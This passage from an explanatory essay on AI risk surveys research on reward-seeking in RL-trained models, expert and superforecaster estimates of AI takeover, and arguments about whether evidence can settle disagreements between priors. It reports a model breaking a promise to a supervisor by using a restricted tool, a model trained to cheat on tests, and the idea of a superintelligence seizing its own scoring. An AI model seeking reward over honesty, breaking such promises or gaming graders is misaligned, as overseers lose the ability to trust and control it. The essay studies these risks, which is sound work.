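They did this at several stages of a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for ability, without safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. In another test, a model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. The documents told it either that the grader rewards finishing at all costs and the leaders want honesty, or the reverse. These are the shares of trials in which it broke the promise:

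| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke the promise about as often before it saw the documents as in the 87% case. The large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. This is worrying because a model that is honest for that reason might stop when it thinks nobody is grading.

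A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes how the team checked the method. They trained three versions of another model, one to flatter a user, one a grader and one OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, each version showed the largest gap in favour of the authority it was trained to flatter. A model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

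This is much better evidence about goals than a count, though it comes mainly from one training run at one company. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports finding no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. Olmo may have had too little of the training, or the effect may depend on details of how o3 was trained. Either way, reinforcement learning doesn't seem to always produce reward-seeking.

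### Why some traits spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a theory that might explain such differences. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reached a similar result with a toy model, in which reward-seeking wins if training is varied enough, however rare it was at the start.

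A made-up example shows how variety could do this. Suppose that each round of training doubles the odds of every strategy that earns reward in it, and that a model starts out a million times more likely to use a specialised trick for a task than to work out what the grader wants. After 30 rounds on one task, the odds of both strategies have doubled 30 times, so the trick is still a million times more likely. If the 30 rounds are instead spread evenly over ten tasks that each need a different trick, the odds of each trick double only three times. Working out what the grader wants earns reward in every round, so its odds double 30 times, which makes it about 134 times more likely than the trick on any of the tasks.

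Doing what the developers intend also works across tasks, so it would spread as fast as reward-seeking wherever graders reward the intended behaviour. If the graders got three of the 30 rounds wrong, reward-seeking would double three more times than following intentions, an eightfold relative gain. A model that began ten times more likely to follow its developers' intentions than to seek reward would still slightly favour following them at the end.

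The calculation has the same form as Bayes' rule, with starting odds multiplied by a factor for what training rewarded. But the starting odds here are a property of the model before reinforcement learning, so researchers can measure them instead of having to choose a partition of all possible goals. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, examines how much those starting odds matter, including "rich-get-richer" effects, where an already common behaviour gets a further advantage.

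The real factors are much harder to find than in this example. Reward-seeking is also only one of several motives that could do well in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes these motives and says there is no particular reason to expect reward-seeking over the others. It is "far from certain" that any of them will appear. Developers can also change what a model generalizes from training, for instance by telling it during training that it may exploit the grader, so that doing so no longer conflicts with its instructions.

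### From today's models to a superintelligence

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow because companies keep using more reinforcement learning and models are getting better at recognising their situation. The o3 results fit that expectation, but early and late stages of one model are much closer to each other than either is to a superintelligence. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls the misbehaviour of current systems "still somewhat incoherent". A model that breaks a promise in a coding test may have no lasting aim that carries over to other situations.

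The measurements could also become less reliable as models improve. Højmark and colleagues show that when GPT-5.5 was told what a grader and a user each preferred, it treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. Their method avoids this by using documents to train the beliefs into the model, but a much more capable system might notice that the documents contradict everything else it knows. A small gap could then mean either that the system has good motives or that it didn't believe the documents.

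The mechanism probably carries over to a superintelligence better than the numbers do. If reinforcement learning produces the superintelligence, traits that earn reward across many tasks will still tend to spread, but the 78-point gap can't be used to estimate how likely that superintelligence is to be a reward-seeker. If AI systems have replaced reinforcement learning with another method by then, even the mechanism may not apply. Researchers could partly test whether it carries over by predicting, before each new generation is trained, which traits will become more common, and checking afterwards.

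These studies give less reason to fear that a superintelligence would want something arbitrary, such as counting grains of sand, and more reason to look at what its graders rewarded for clues to what it would want. Its effect on people is still uncertain. A system that wants high scores has a reason to behave well while people control the scoring, but also to take over the scoring if it can.

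## Estimates from expert judgement and forecasting tournaments

A superintelligence with the goal of taking over its own scoring could do so only if developers released it and people failed to stop it. No theory or historical record gives odds for events like these, so some researchers rely on the judgement of people who have thought carefully about them.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), Joe Carlsmith, who later wrote the report on schemers, estimated the chance that AI systems cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 by seeking power. He meant an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have, so people might survive one. He divided the claim into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier steps had happened. In 2023, 21 superforecasters reviewed his report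 and gave their own probabilities:

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at important tasks such as science or persuasion | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
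| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power as a result | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

Carlsmith's six numbers multiply to about 5%:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

Modest changes to the steps' probabilities change this result substantially. Raising each step's probability by ten percentage points, with the last capped at 100%, gives about 13%, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.6%. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he said that even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%.

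If the first two steps are taken as given, the probabilities of the other four multiply to 9.9%. This is the closest Carlsmith's estimates come to a forecast of the aftermath, although his argument doesn't require superintelligent systems or an intelligence explosion. An explosion would probably make the later steps more likely. Carlsmith expected people to respond to serious failures with recalls, laws and perhaps global bans, and thought that rapid growth in AI ability would leave them less time to do so.

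The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps and much less worried about the last three. They thought people would probably build such systems and find them hard to make safe, but would nearly always contain the damage. The disagreement about the last step is partly about values, because that step concerns how bad the future would be if people had lost control to AI systems.

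The superforecasters' median estimates for the separate steps multiply to 0.2%, but their median overall estimate for the same claim was 1%. The two figures can differ because the median forecaster may be a different person for each estimate. The superforecasters also answered a separate question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever people can. Assuming AGI would arrive by 2070, they put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%. Carlsmith changed his view only somewhat after reading their reviews, because he did not find most of their arguments persuasive and their skill on long-run questions was less proven.

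### Whether more steps make a smaller number

One objection to this kind of estimate is what Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to call any single step nearly certain, so adding steps drives down the product of the probabilities. If a forecaster never gives a step more than 80%, the product can't exceed 26% for six steps or 7% for twelve.

Forecasters also find it hard to imagine properly that the earlier steps have already happened. If AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts to prevent it, we would have learned that our safeguards were weaker than we had thought. The probability of the next step should then be higher than it seems today.

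Nate Soares, who was invited to review a draft of Carlsmith's report, objected that it might be more natural to treat catastrophe as something that can happen in many ways. If people had to get four things right to survive, and each had an 80% chance of going right, the chance of catastrophe would be 59%. Under this framing, reluctance to assign probabilities above 80% makes the danger look large rather than small. Another reviewer complained that Carlsmith had asked how people might avoid a catastrophe, when he should have asked how they might reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely.

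Carlsmith accepted that his six steps leave out some routes to catastrophe, and would have added a percentage point or two for them. But he pointed out that some events require many things to happen, and that an argument with few steps can hide this. He also rewrote the argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, because he was used to thinking in six steps and deliberately kept the two versions consistent. Three-step estimates from people who had never seen the six steps would be a better test.

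Stating the result positively can also change how it sounds. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a reader noted that a 5% chance of disaster means being about 95% confident that there won't be one by 2070, which seemed "an awful lot of confidence". Carlsmith also wrote out positive versions and kept his numbers the same.

### The 2022 tournament

It takes more than one forecaster to show how much an estimate depends on who makes it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 superforecasters and experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But the same write-up includes answers about AI from 88 superforecasters, so the two totals may be swapped.

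The tournament lasted from June to October and had four stages. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then joined separate online groups for superforecasters and experts. In later stages, superforecasters and experts could exchange arguments with each other. Teams wrote up their reasoning, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

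The organisers couldn't pay people in 2022 for being right about 2100, so most of the money rewarded things such as persuasive arguments and correct forecasts of smaller events that might lead to extinction (Astral Codex Ten, *The Extinction Tournament*). For questions about the years after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will answer. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends such measures for subjects where accuracy is slow or impossible to score.

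These were the median forecasts for AI at the end:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
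| AI extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups differ much less on how likely an AI catastrophe is to end in extinction. Dividing each group's extinction estimate by its catastrophe estimate gives about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the AI experts, though ratios of medians are only a rough guide. For nuclear weapons, the superforecasters' ratio is about 2%. They thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

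Sceptical forecasters argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, and that an AI would gain little by hunting down people in remote places. They also expected people to defend themselves. Others replied that an AI might need to succeed only once, and that it might kill people unintentionally by using up resources they need or by fighting another AI.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither side's arguments had materially changed the other's views. Agreement within the groups changed more. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar) reports that, on a question about when advanced AI would arrive, the spread of the superforecasters' central estimates shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the AI experts' spread grew by 35%. Only nine AI experts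 answered that question, so one or two people could account for much of the increase.

Reciprocal scoring seemed to favour the sceptics. Among the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers, the median chance of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of AI experts, just five people, it was 0.24%. But the superforecasters did better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters' answers. They belong to a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so they may simply have known one another's opinions well. If everyone in a group shares a mistake, reciprocal scoring gives the best score to the person who predicts that mistake most accurately.

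The two groups disagreed about probabilities, but when the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different existential risks, both gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters probably thought that AI risk was small but that efforts to reduce it received too little money.

### The gap once AGI is assumed

The tournament's main forecasts combine the chance that advanced AI arrives with the chance that it then kills everyone. A survey after the tournament separated them by asking people to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. These are the median chances of extinction among the people who answered:

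| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

The groups' estimates differ by little more than a factor of two when both assume AGI arrives and consider an extra century. That is a small difference for a question on which people's estimates often differ by factors of hundreds. Much of the original gap therefore seems to concern whether AGI arrives and how quickly extinction would follow.

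However, the survey is much weaker evidence than the tournament. It offered no rewards for accuracy, and some of the answers contradict each other. The AI experts gave a 15% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 5% chance by 2100. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because any year before 2070 is also before 2100. The superforecasters made a smaller version of the same error, giving 3.8% for 2070 and 3% for 2100. Since the experts' figure fell threefold when it should not have fallen at all, a gap of 2.3 times might be partly noise.

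Answers also depend on how a question is worded. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least a 50% chance, yet about 38% agreed with the statement that it would arrive within 50 years, or by 2072. The difference was larger among all experts, at 36% and 61%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later attempt to find the sources of the disagreement. The institute brought together 22 domain experts and generalist forecasters who disagreed about the danger from AI over the next century. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other.

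In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find earlier events whose outcomes would be informative about AI risk, and produced 75 forecasting questions. Such questions are useful only if people say beforehand how much each answer would change their minds. Otherwise both sides can explain the result afterwards without changing their views.

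### Forecasts that now have answers

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups underestimated AI. Three of the results concern standard tests of language models, and the fourth is the success at the International Mathematical Olympiad that Williams mentioned, a gold-medal performance:

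| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. We can treat those ratios as likelihood ratios between the two groups' views of AI progress. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts' view by a factor of about 65. But the same advances in language models drove all four, so the true factor is much smaller, perhaps not far above the 3.7 from the Olympiad alone.

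Experts also expected more progress than superforecasters in green technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram. Superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts may expect rapid progress in their own fields whether or not it is coming, in which case their success in forecasting AI was partly luck.

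Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still didn't beat extending the trend.

The institute then checked whether people's short-run accuracy was correlated with their estimates of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This weakens the hint from reciprocal scoring that better forecasters worry less. Skill may still make a difference, since 38 questions are a small test and many of them concerned rare events or slow trends that most people forecast correctly.

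More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute introduced the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly collects experts' forecasts of AI progress. Unlike a single tournament, repeated forecasts can show how quickly experts respond to surprises.

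### Christiano's forecasts for one and three years

The tournament forecasts date from October 2022, just before the launch of ChatGPT, so they shouldn't stand in for what the same people think now. Some of the newest individual estimates are far higher. Besides his forecasts for the next year, Christiano gave one for three years in November 2026, and most of them depend on what AI developers do:

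| Event | Condition | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence within a year | Developers don't slow down | About 1 in 3 |
| Takeover within a year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Takeover within a year | Developers go at full speed | Significantly above 10% |
| Takeover within three years | Development continues as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |

The three-year estimate comes from the Toronto lectures that Wells reports. Christiano hoped the true figure was lower, because governments might slow development, but he thought the risk would still be "exceptionally high".

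A 50% risk over three years is equivalent to a constant risk of about 21% a year. Christiano said that much of the risk lies beyond the first year, so his full-speed figure for the first year is presumably between 10% and 21%. The one-in-three chance of superintelligence has nearly the same condition, so these figures can be combined. If a takeover within a year requires superintelligence within that year, his numbers imply a chance of roughly 30% to 60% that superintelligence leads to a takeover in that time. This excludes later takeovers, so his figure for the whole aftermath would be higher.

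Christiano's reasons concern how soon superintelligence might arrive and whether people could control it. Constantin reports that Christiano pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and to METR's findings at Anthropic. In Patel's summary, Christiano gives no single current approach to control better than even odds of working on a superintelligence. He hopes that AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion.

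Recent evidence seems to have changed Christiano's view of when superintelligence will arrive more than his view of what follows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observes that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016. Mathematical results and faster research are much stronger evidence about when superintelligence might arrive than about whether it would take over, and someone who shared Christiano's dates could still think a takeover unlikely.

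### What survival would show

Some of Christiano's forecasts have a deadline close enough to check, but the check on takeover is very weak. Suppose that one forecaster gives a 10% chance of takeover within a year and another gives 1%. If the year passes without one, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{0.90}{0.99} \approx 0.91$$

Someone who began with equal confidence in the two forecasters would now have 48% confidence in the more worried one. If both repeated their forecasts every year and no takeover occurred for ten years, that confidence would fall to 28%. A takeover in the first year would instead favour the more worried forecaster by ten to one, but that evidence would probably come too late to help.

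Christiano's forecast of superintelligence is easier to test. If a sceptic gives it a 2% chance within a year, its arrival would favour Christiano's forecast over the sceptic's by about 17 to 1, and its absence would favour the sceptic's by about 1.5 to 1. But like the AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027, Christiano's would go untested if developers took his advice to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better.

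### Why a good record may not carry over

A RAND review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues 2026), examines whether calibration on questions with known answers is a reason to trust forecasts of AGI. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and people directed, checked and revised it. Sarma and colleagues note that AGI is a one-time event, so no forecaster has a record of predicting it. Earlier predictions were mostly informal and vague, and an analysis of 95 of them, cited in the review, found that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed.

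Someone can be well calibrated on near-term, precise questions, such as whether an AI system will reach a given score by a given date, but badly calibrated on distant, vague ones. Superforecasters usually lack expertise in AI, and AI researchers usually lack skill at forecasting. According to Sarma and colleagues, there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group.

The rule that predicts no change did at least as well as the individual forecasters in the tournament, and it would keep doing well until an intelligence explosion began. Its record would look the same whether or not the world was heading for an explosion, so the likelihood ratio between those two cases is about 1. Human forecasters are more flexible than this rule, but they would also score well if they habitually expected less change than the headlines suggest.

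Weather forecasters can become well calibrated because they find out the next day whether it rained. People who forecast the aftermath of an intelligence explosion get no such feedback, so their figures could be ten times too high or too low without anything in their experience showing it.

Surveys of AI researchers suggest that expert estimates can be unreliable even for when advanced AI will arrive, let alone for what happens afterwards. In the 2023 survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. When the researchers were asked about the full automation of labour instead, the median was 2116. Full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, but it is hard to believe that this would take 69 years if the machines could already do every task better.

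Forecasters' track record on AGI's arrival would also leave open the question of what happens afterwards. If AGI arrived in 2030 and Bostrom affirmed it, the AI experts would deserve more trust on the pace of AI, because they had thought this nine times as likely as the superforecasters had. But in the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave extinction by 2100 a 1% chance and the AI experts gave it 6%. Both figures already assumed that AGI would arrive, so its arrival would give neither group a reason to change them.

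## Whether evidence can overcome disagreement between priors

The superforecasters and AI experts could watch AGI arrive and still disagree about extinction. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay posted on LessWrong in February 2026, argues that such disagreement could survive almost any observation people could make before an AI catastrophe. The essay accepts Bayes' rule and says that putting numbers on uncertainty is usually a good idea, but it criticizes the precise figures that people give for doom or utopia.

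The author calls a probability canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks converge on it given the available evidence. The chance that a particular asteroid will hit Earth and cause mass extinction is canonical, even though nobody has watched such an impact, because each new observation narrows down the asteroid's orbit and astronomers who started with different guesses soon reach similar estimates. The author thinks the probability of an AI catastrophe is not canonical, because a theory in which superintelligence kills everyone and a theory in which it doesn't can predict exactly the same events up to the catastrophe. The likelihood ratio between them is then about 1, so everyone keeps their prior, which the author calls evidential screening.

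### Two people who see the same evidence

Suppose a sceptic gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance and a worried person gives it 90%. Their odds are 1 to 9 and 9 to 1. Each year brings evidence that is 1.1 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Over ten years, both people multiply their odds by $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6:

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 1.1^{10} \approx 0.29 \qquad\qquad 9 \times 1.1^{10} \approx 23$$

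The table converts these odds back into probabilities, and compares them with the effect of one observation that has a likelihood ratio of 100:

| | Sceptic | Worried person |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 90% |
| After ten years of weak evidence | 22% | 96% |
| After one strong observation instead | 92% | 99.9% |

The worried person's odds are 81 times the sceptic's in every row, because both people multiply their odds by the same number. Evidence that they interpret in the same way can narrow their disagreement only by bringing both so close to certainty that an 81-fold difference in odds amounts to a few percentage points. The weak evidence would have to favour the same conclusion every year for 48 years to shift their odds as much as the one strong observation.

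Priors therefore matter a great deal if all the evidence before the event is weak, and much less if some of it is strong. The author thinks all of it is weak, and writes that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors in place. That is true only for some theories. If a theory gives a 1% chance of catastrophe every year, a thousand quiet years count against it by about 23,000 to 1. But if a theory predicts catastrophe only once a superintelligence exists, years without one don't count against it at all. Most forecasts of the aftermath of an intelligence explosion are of this second kind.

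### Steps that assume an ideal reasoner

The author argues that averaging over many theories, including moderate ones, need not give a more stable answer, because the weights can depend on the language used to describe the theories. The prior used by the ideal learner AIXI, for example, halves a theory's weight for each extra bit of description. The author imagines one language that makes Yudkowsky's ideas about misaligned AI easy to express, and another that suits Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing, which compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. The author stresses that these are illustrations and that neither man has built such a model.

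Suppose catastrophe has a 90% chance under the dangerous theories taken together and a 1% chance under the safe ones. If the language describes the dangerous theories in ten fewer bits, they get 1,024 times the weight of the safe ones, and the overall chance of catastrophe is 90%. If it instead describes the safe theories in ten fewer bits, the overall chance is 1.1%. Including moderate theories doesn't prevent this swing, the author argues, because a change of language can make a whole family of theories simpler at once.

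This step assumes that people set their priors by the length of computer programs. The author agrees that nobody's brain works like that, but argues that if an ideal reasoner can't escape the problem, people can't either. For people, though, the step adds little to the partition problem. The choice of language sets only the starting odds, which evidence can change. Evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 1,000 would cancel a ten-bit advantage. Changing the language can alter a description's length by only a limited amount, which the author calls "massive" in this case but doesn't estimate.

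The same news can move two camps in opposite directions, and this argument doesn't assume an ideal reasoner. Suppose a company releases a model that finds a large number of unknown security flaws in software. One camp concludes that AI's abilities are growing faster than people's control over it, and raises its estimate of the risk. The other expects the shock to make governments act in time, and lowers its estimate.

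The author treats the gap between the camps as a random walk, in which each piece of news either narrows or widens the gap. If more than half of the news widens it, the camps will probably never agree. If slightly less than half does, agreement takes a long time. Suppose each piece of news changes the 81-fold difference in odds by a factor of 1.1. If every piece narrows the difference, it disappears after about 46 pieces. If 45% of the pieces widen it, it takes about 460 pieces on average to disappear.

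The random walk is an idealisation, since real news comes in very different sizes. The camps' opposite readings also contain predictions that people can check. For example, the camp that saw the security flaws as a useful shock expects governments to tighten their rules soon afterwards, and has to reconsider if they do nothing. Permanent disagreement is certain only in extreme cases. The essay cites a proof by Nielsen and Stewart that rational people can stay divided for ever despite seeing the same evidence if each gives zero probability to something the other thinks possible.

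### Whether anyone could verify a permanent loss

The essay's other main argument starts from a common definition of existential catastrophe, the permanent loss of humanity's potential. A forecaster could try to estimate its probability by simulating many possible futures and counting the ones that qualify. But a simulation has to stop at some point, and humanity might recover one step later, so any program that always gives an answer in finite time must misclassify some futures. The essay proves that reducing these errors takes extra information that cannot be computed or obtained from data, so the forecaster has to supply it.

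This proof makes the idealised assumptions that the future goes on for ever and can carry out any computation, and that possible futures are weighted by the length of the programs that produce them. Even then, it guarantees only a tiny error. The minimum error halves with each extra bit in the classifying program, so for a program only a hundred bits long it is of the order of 1 in $10^{30}$, up to a constant factor. The actual error could be much larger, but the proof gives no reason to think it is.

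Forecasters can also avoid the problem by asking about an outcome that people could observe. The 2022 tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, which someone could in principle check by counting on a given day. Unlike Carlsmith's definition, this one leaves out a world in which people survive but have permanently lost control. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers definitions based on a loss in the future's expected value, as assessed after the event. People could apply such a definition without waiting until the end of time, but they would need probabilities for what happens after the event. Two people with different priors could therefore disagree about whether a catastrophe had already occurred.

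### Aliens who have never seen an impact

A commenter on LessWrong objected to the essay by describing intelligent aliens on an Earth-sized planet that no meteor has ever hit. Through their telescopes, they see a meteor the size of the Moon heading straight for them. They know physics and geology well enough to work out what will happen, even though they have never seen an impact. The commenter argued that it would be absurd for them to call the chance of extinction unknowable.

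The commenter also argued that much ordinary evidence bears on AI catastrophe. People who argue about it appeal to claims about algorithms, economics and politics, and their opponents challenge those claims with other facts about the world. An ideal reasoner with unlimited patience could surely follow this argument to the end. It could even simulate a million civilisations, atom by atom, to see what happened to them as they built superintelligence.

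The author agreed about the meteor, an event without precedent whose mechanism the aliens know. But people who disagree about AI disagree about the mechanism itself. More evidence helps only if it discriminates between their theories. If a theory of doom through deceptive AI and a theory of safety through good institutions both predict the present perfectly, no amount of computing will produce evidence to tell them apart. Even someone who had simulated every atom would still have to decide which arrangements count as doom.

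The concession about the meteor makes the essay's title too broad, because the obstacle is disagreement about the mechanism, not a lack of precedent. The physicists who worked out whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere had no precedent either, but they agreed on the mechanism.

The commenter is probably also right about the ideal reasoner. In the essay, this reasoner has unlimited computing power, and the physics of ordinary matter is well established. It could calculate everything that follows from that physics, and would learn a lot about which theories of superintelligence are wrong. Real people can't do this calculation, so the essay's conclusion is more plausible for us than for the ideal reasoner.

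The remaining claim is that the rival theories predict the same evidence. The essay presents this as proven, but its mathematical appendix only defines evidential screening, and the main theorem derives what follows if it holds. Whether it holds for AI is an empirical question. People can also easily make two theories fit the past equally well by adjusting them afterwards. A theory in which training reliably produces the motives developers intend would not have predicted that o3 would increasingly side with its grader. Adding an exception for that result makes the theory longer, and the author's own kind of prior gives longer theories less weight.

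Evidence like the o3 study can therefore distinguish between theories, but only for part of the forecast. Suppose a catastrophe requires a superintelligence to have bad goals and also to succeed in pursuing them. The sceptic gives these steps probabilities of 20% and 50%, so the forecast of catastrophe is 10%. The worried person gives both steps 95%, so the forecast is 90%. Researchers then find evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 100, that training produces bad goals. The sceptic's probability of bad goals rises to 96%, but the overall forecast rises only to 48%, while the worried person's rises to 95%. The remaining 47-point gap comes almost entirely from their disagreement about whether the system would succeed, which the finding provides no evidence about.

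Evidential screening is most convincing for the last step, from AI systems that cannot take over to one that can. Theories that disagree about what happens once a system can take over may agree about everything before then, so evidence from weaker systems may not distinguish between them.

### Agreeing in advance what an observation would mean

One proposed remedy is for the two camps to agree on a precursor, an event that must come before the catastrophe and that everyone could observe. An example is an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources by itself. The camps must also agree beforehand on which direction the observation should shift their views.

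Suppose both camps agree that such a theft has a 40% chance of happening in the next five years if a catastrophe is coming, and a 0.4% chance if it isn't. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 100, and the sceptic goes from 10% to 92%. If it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.996, or about 0.6. The sceptic then goes to 6% and the worried person to 84%. A precursor like this can quickly settle the dispute in favour of the worried person, but five years without one would reassure both of them only slightly.

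The *Conditional Trees* interviews were a search for events like this, but getting both sides to commit to the numbers is harder. A sceptic who doubts that the theft would mean much has no reason to accept the 0.4%, so the original disagreement returns in a smaller form. This smaller disagreement is about thefts of computing power, though, and there is more evidence about those than about the end of the world.

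### Probabilities as predictions of a model

Höltgen's *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that asteroid odds and AI odds are different in kind. On this account, every probability is the output of a prediction method. Someone picks out a few features of a situation, ignores the rest, and applies a rule that turns them into a number. When doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they presumably classed her as a woman with a certain gene mutation and looked up how often such women get the disease. Even a casino's roulette odds depend on ignoring most of the facts about each spin. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that took more of those facts into account and predicted the results better than the official odds.

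Probabilities are useful, Höltgen argues, when they are calibrated over a set of events. This means that the predictions $p_i$ add up to the number of events that happen, where $y_i$ is 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\sum_i p_i = \sum_i y_i$$

Someone who cares equally about every event in the set can use calibrated predictions to work out how well a policy will turn out overall, but not which events will happen. Höltgen also shows that an inaccurate method rarely gets a good record by chance. If a method is off by 20 percentage points on average across a large population of cases, it would look accurate to within 5 points in fewer than 0.4% of all possible samples of 500 cases. But a good record supports using the method only on new cases that resemble the old ones.

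Asteroid forecasts and AI forecasts both depend on a model, but astronomers have tested theirs on the orbits of many other bodies. There is no comparable set of cases for testing a forecast of what follows an intelligence explosion. Adding it to a list of other forecasts doesn't test it either. In a set of 38 questions, like the tournament's resolved ones, changing one answer from 10% to 90% shifts the average prediction by only about 2 percentage points, so a forecaster could be well calibrated on the whole set and badly wrong about the most important question.

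### One best guess

People who can't settle such a disagreement still have to act, and so does anyone who finds both sides persuasive. A common view is that they should act on a single best guess, because their choices imply one anyway. If a government refuses to spend £1 billion on a precaution that would prevent £100 billion of damage, it is acting as if the probability of that damage is below 1%. The statistician Leonard Savage proved more generally that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions behaves as though they were maximising expected value under some set of exact probabilities.

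Anthony DiGiovanni argues against this view in *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025). The probabilities in Savage's theorem describe a person's behaviour and need not match their beliefs. People also choose for reasons other than the total consequences, such as a duty to stop a wrong that is happening now. The government might refuse to pay because it thinks it has no right to spend taxpayers' money that way.

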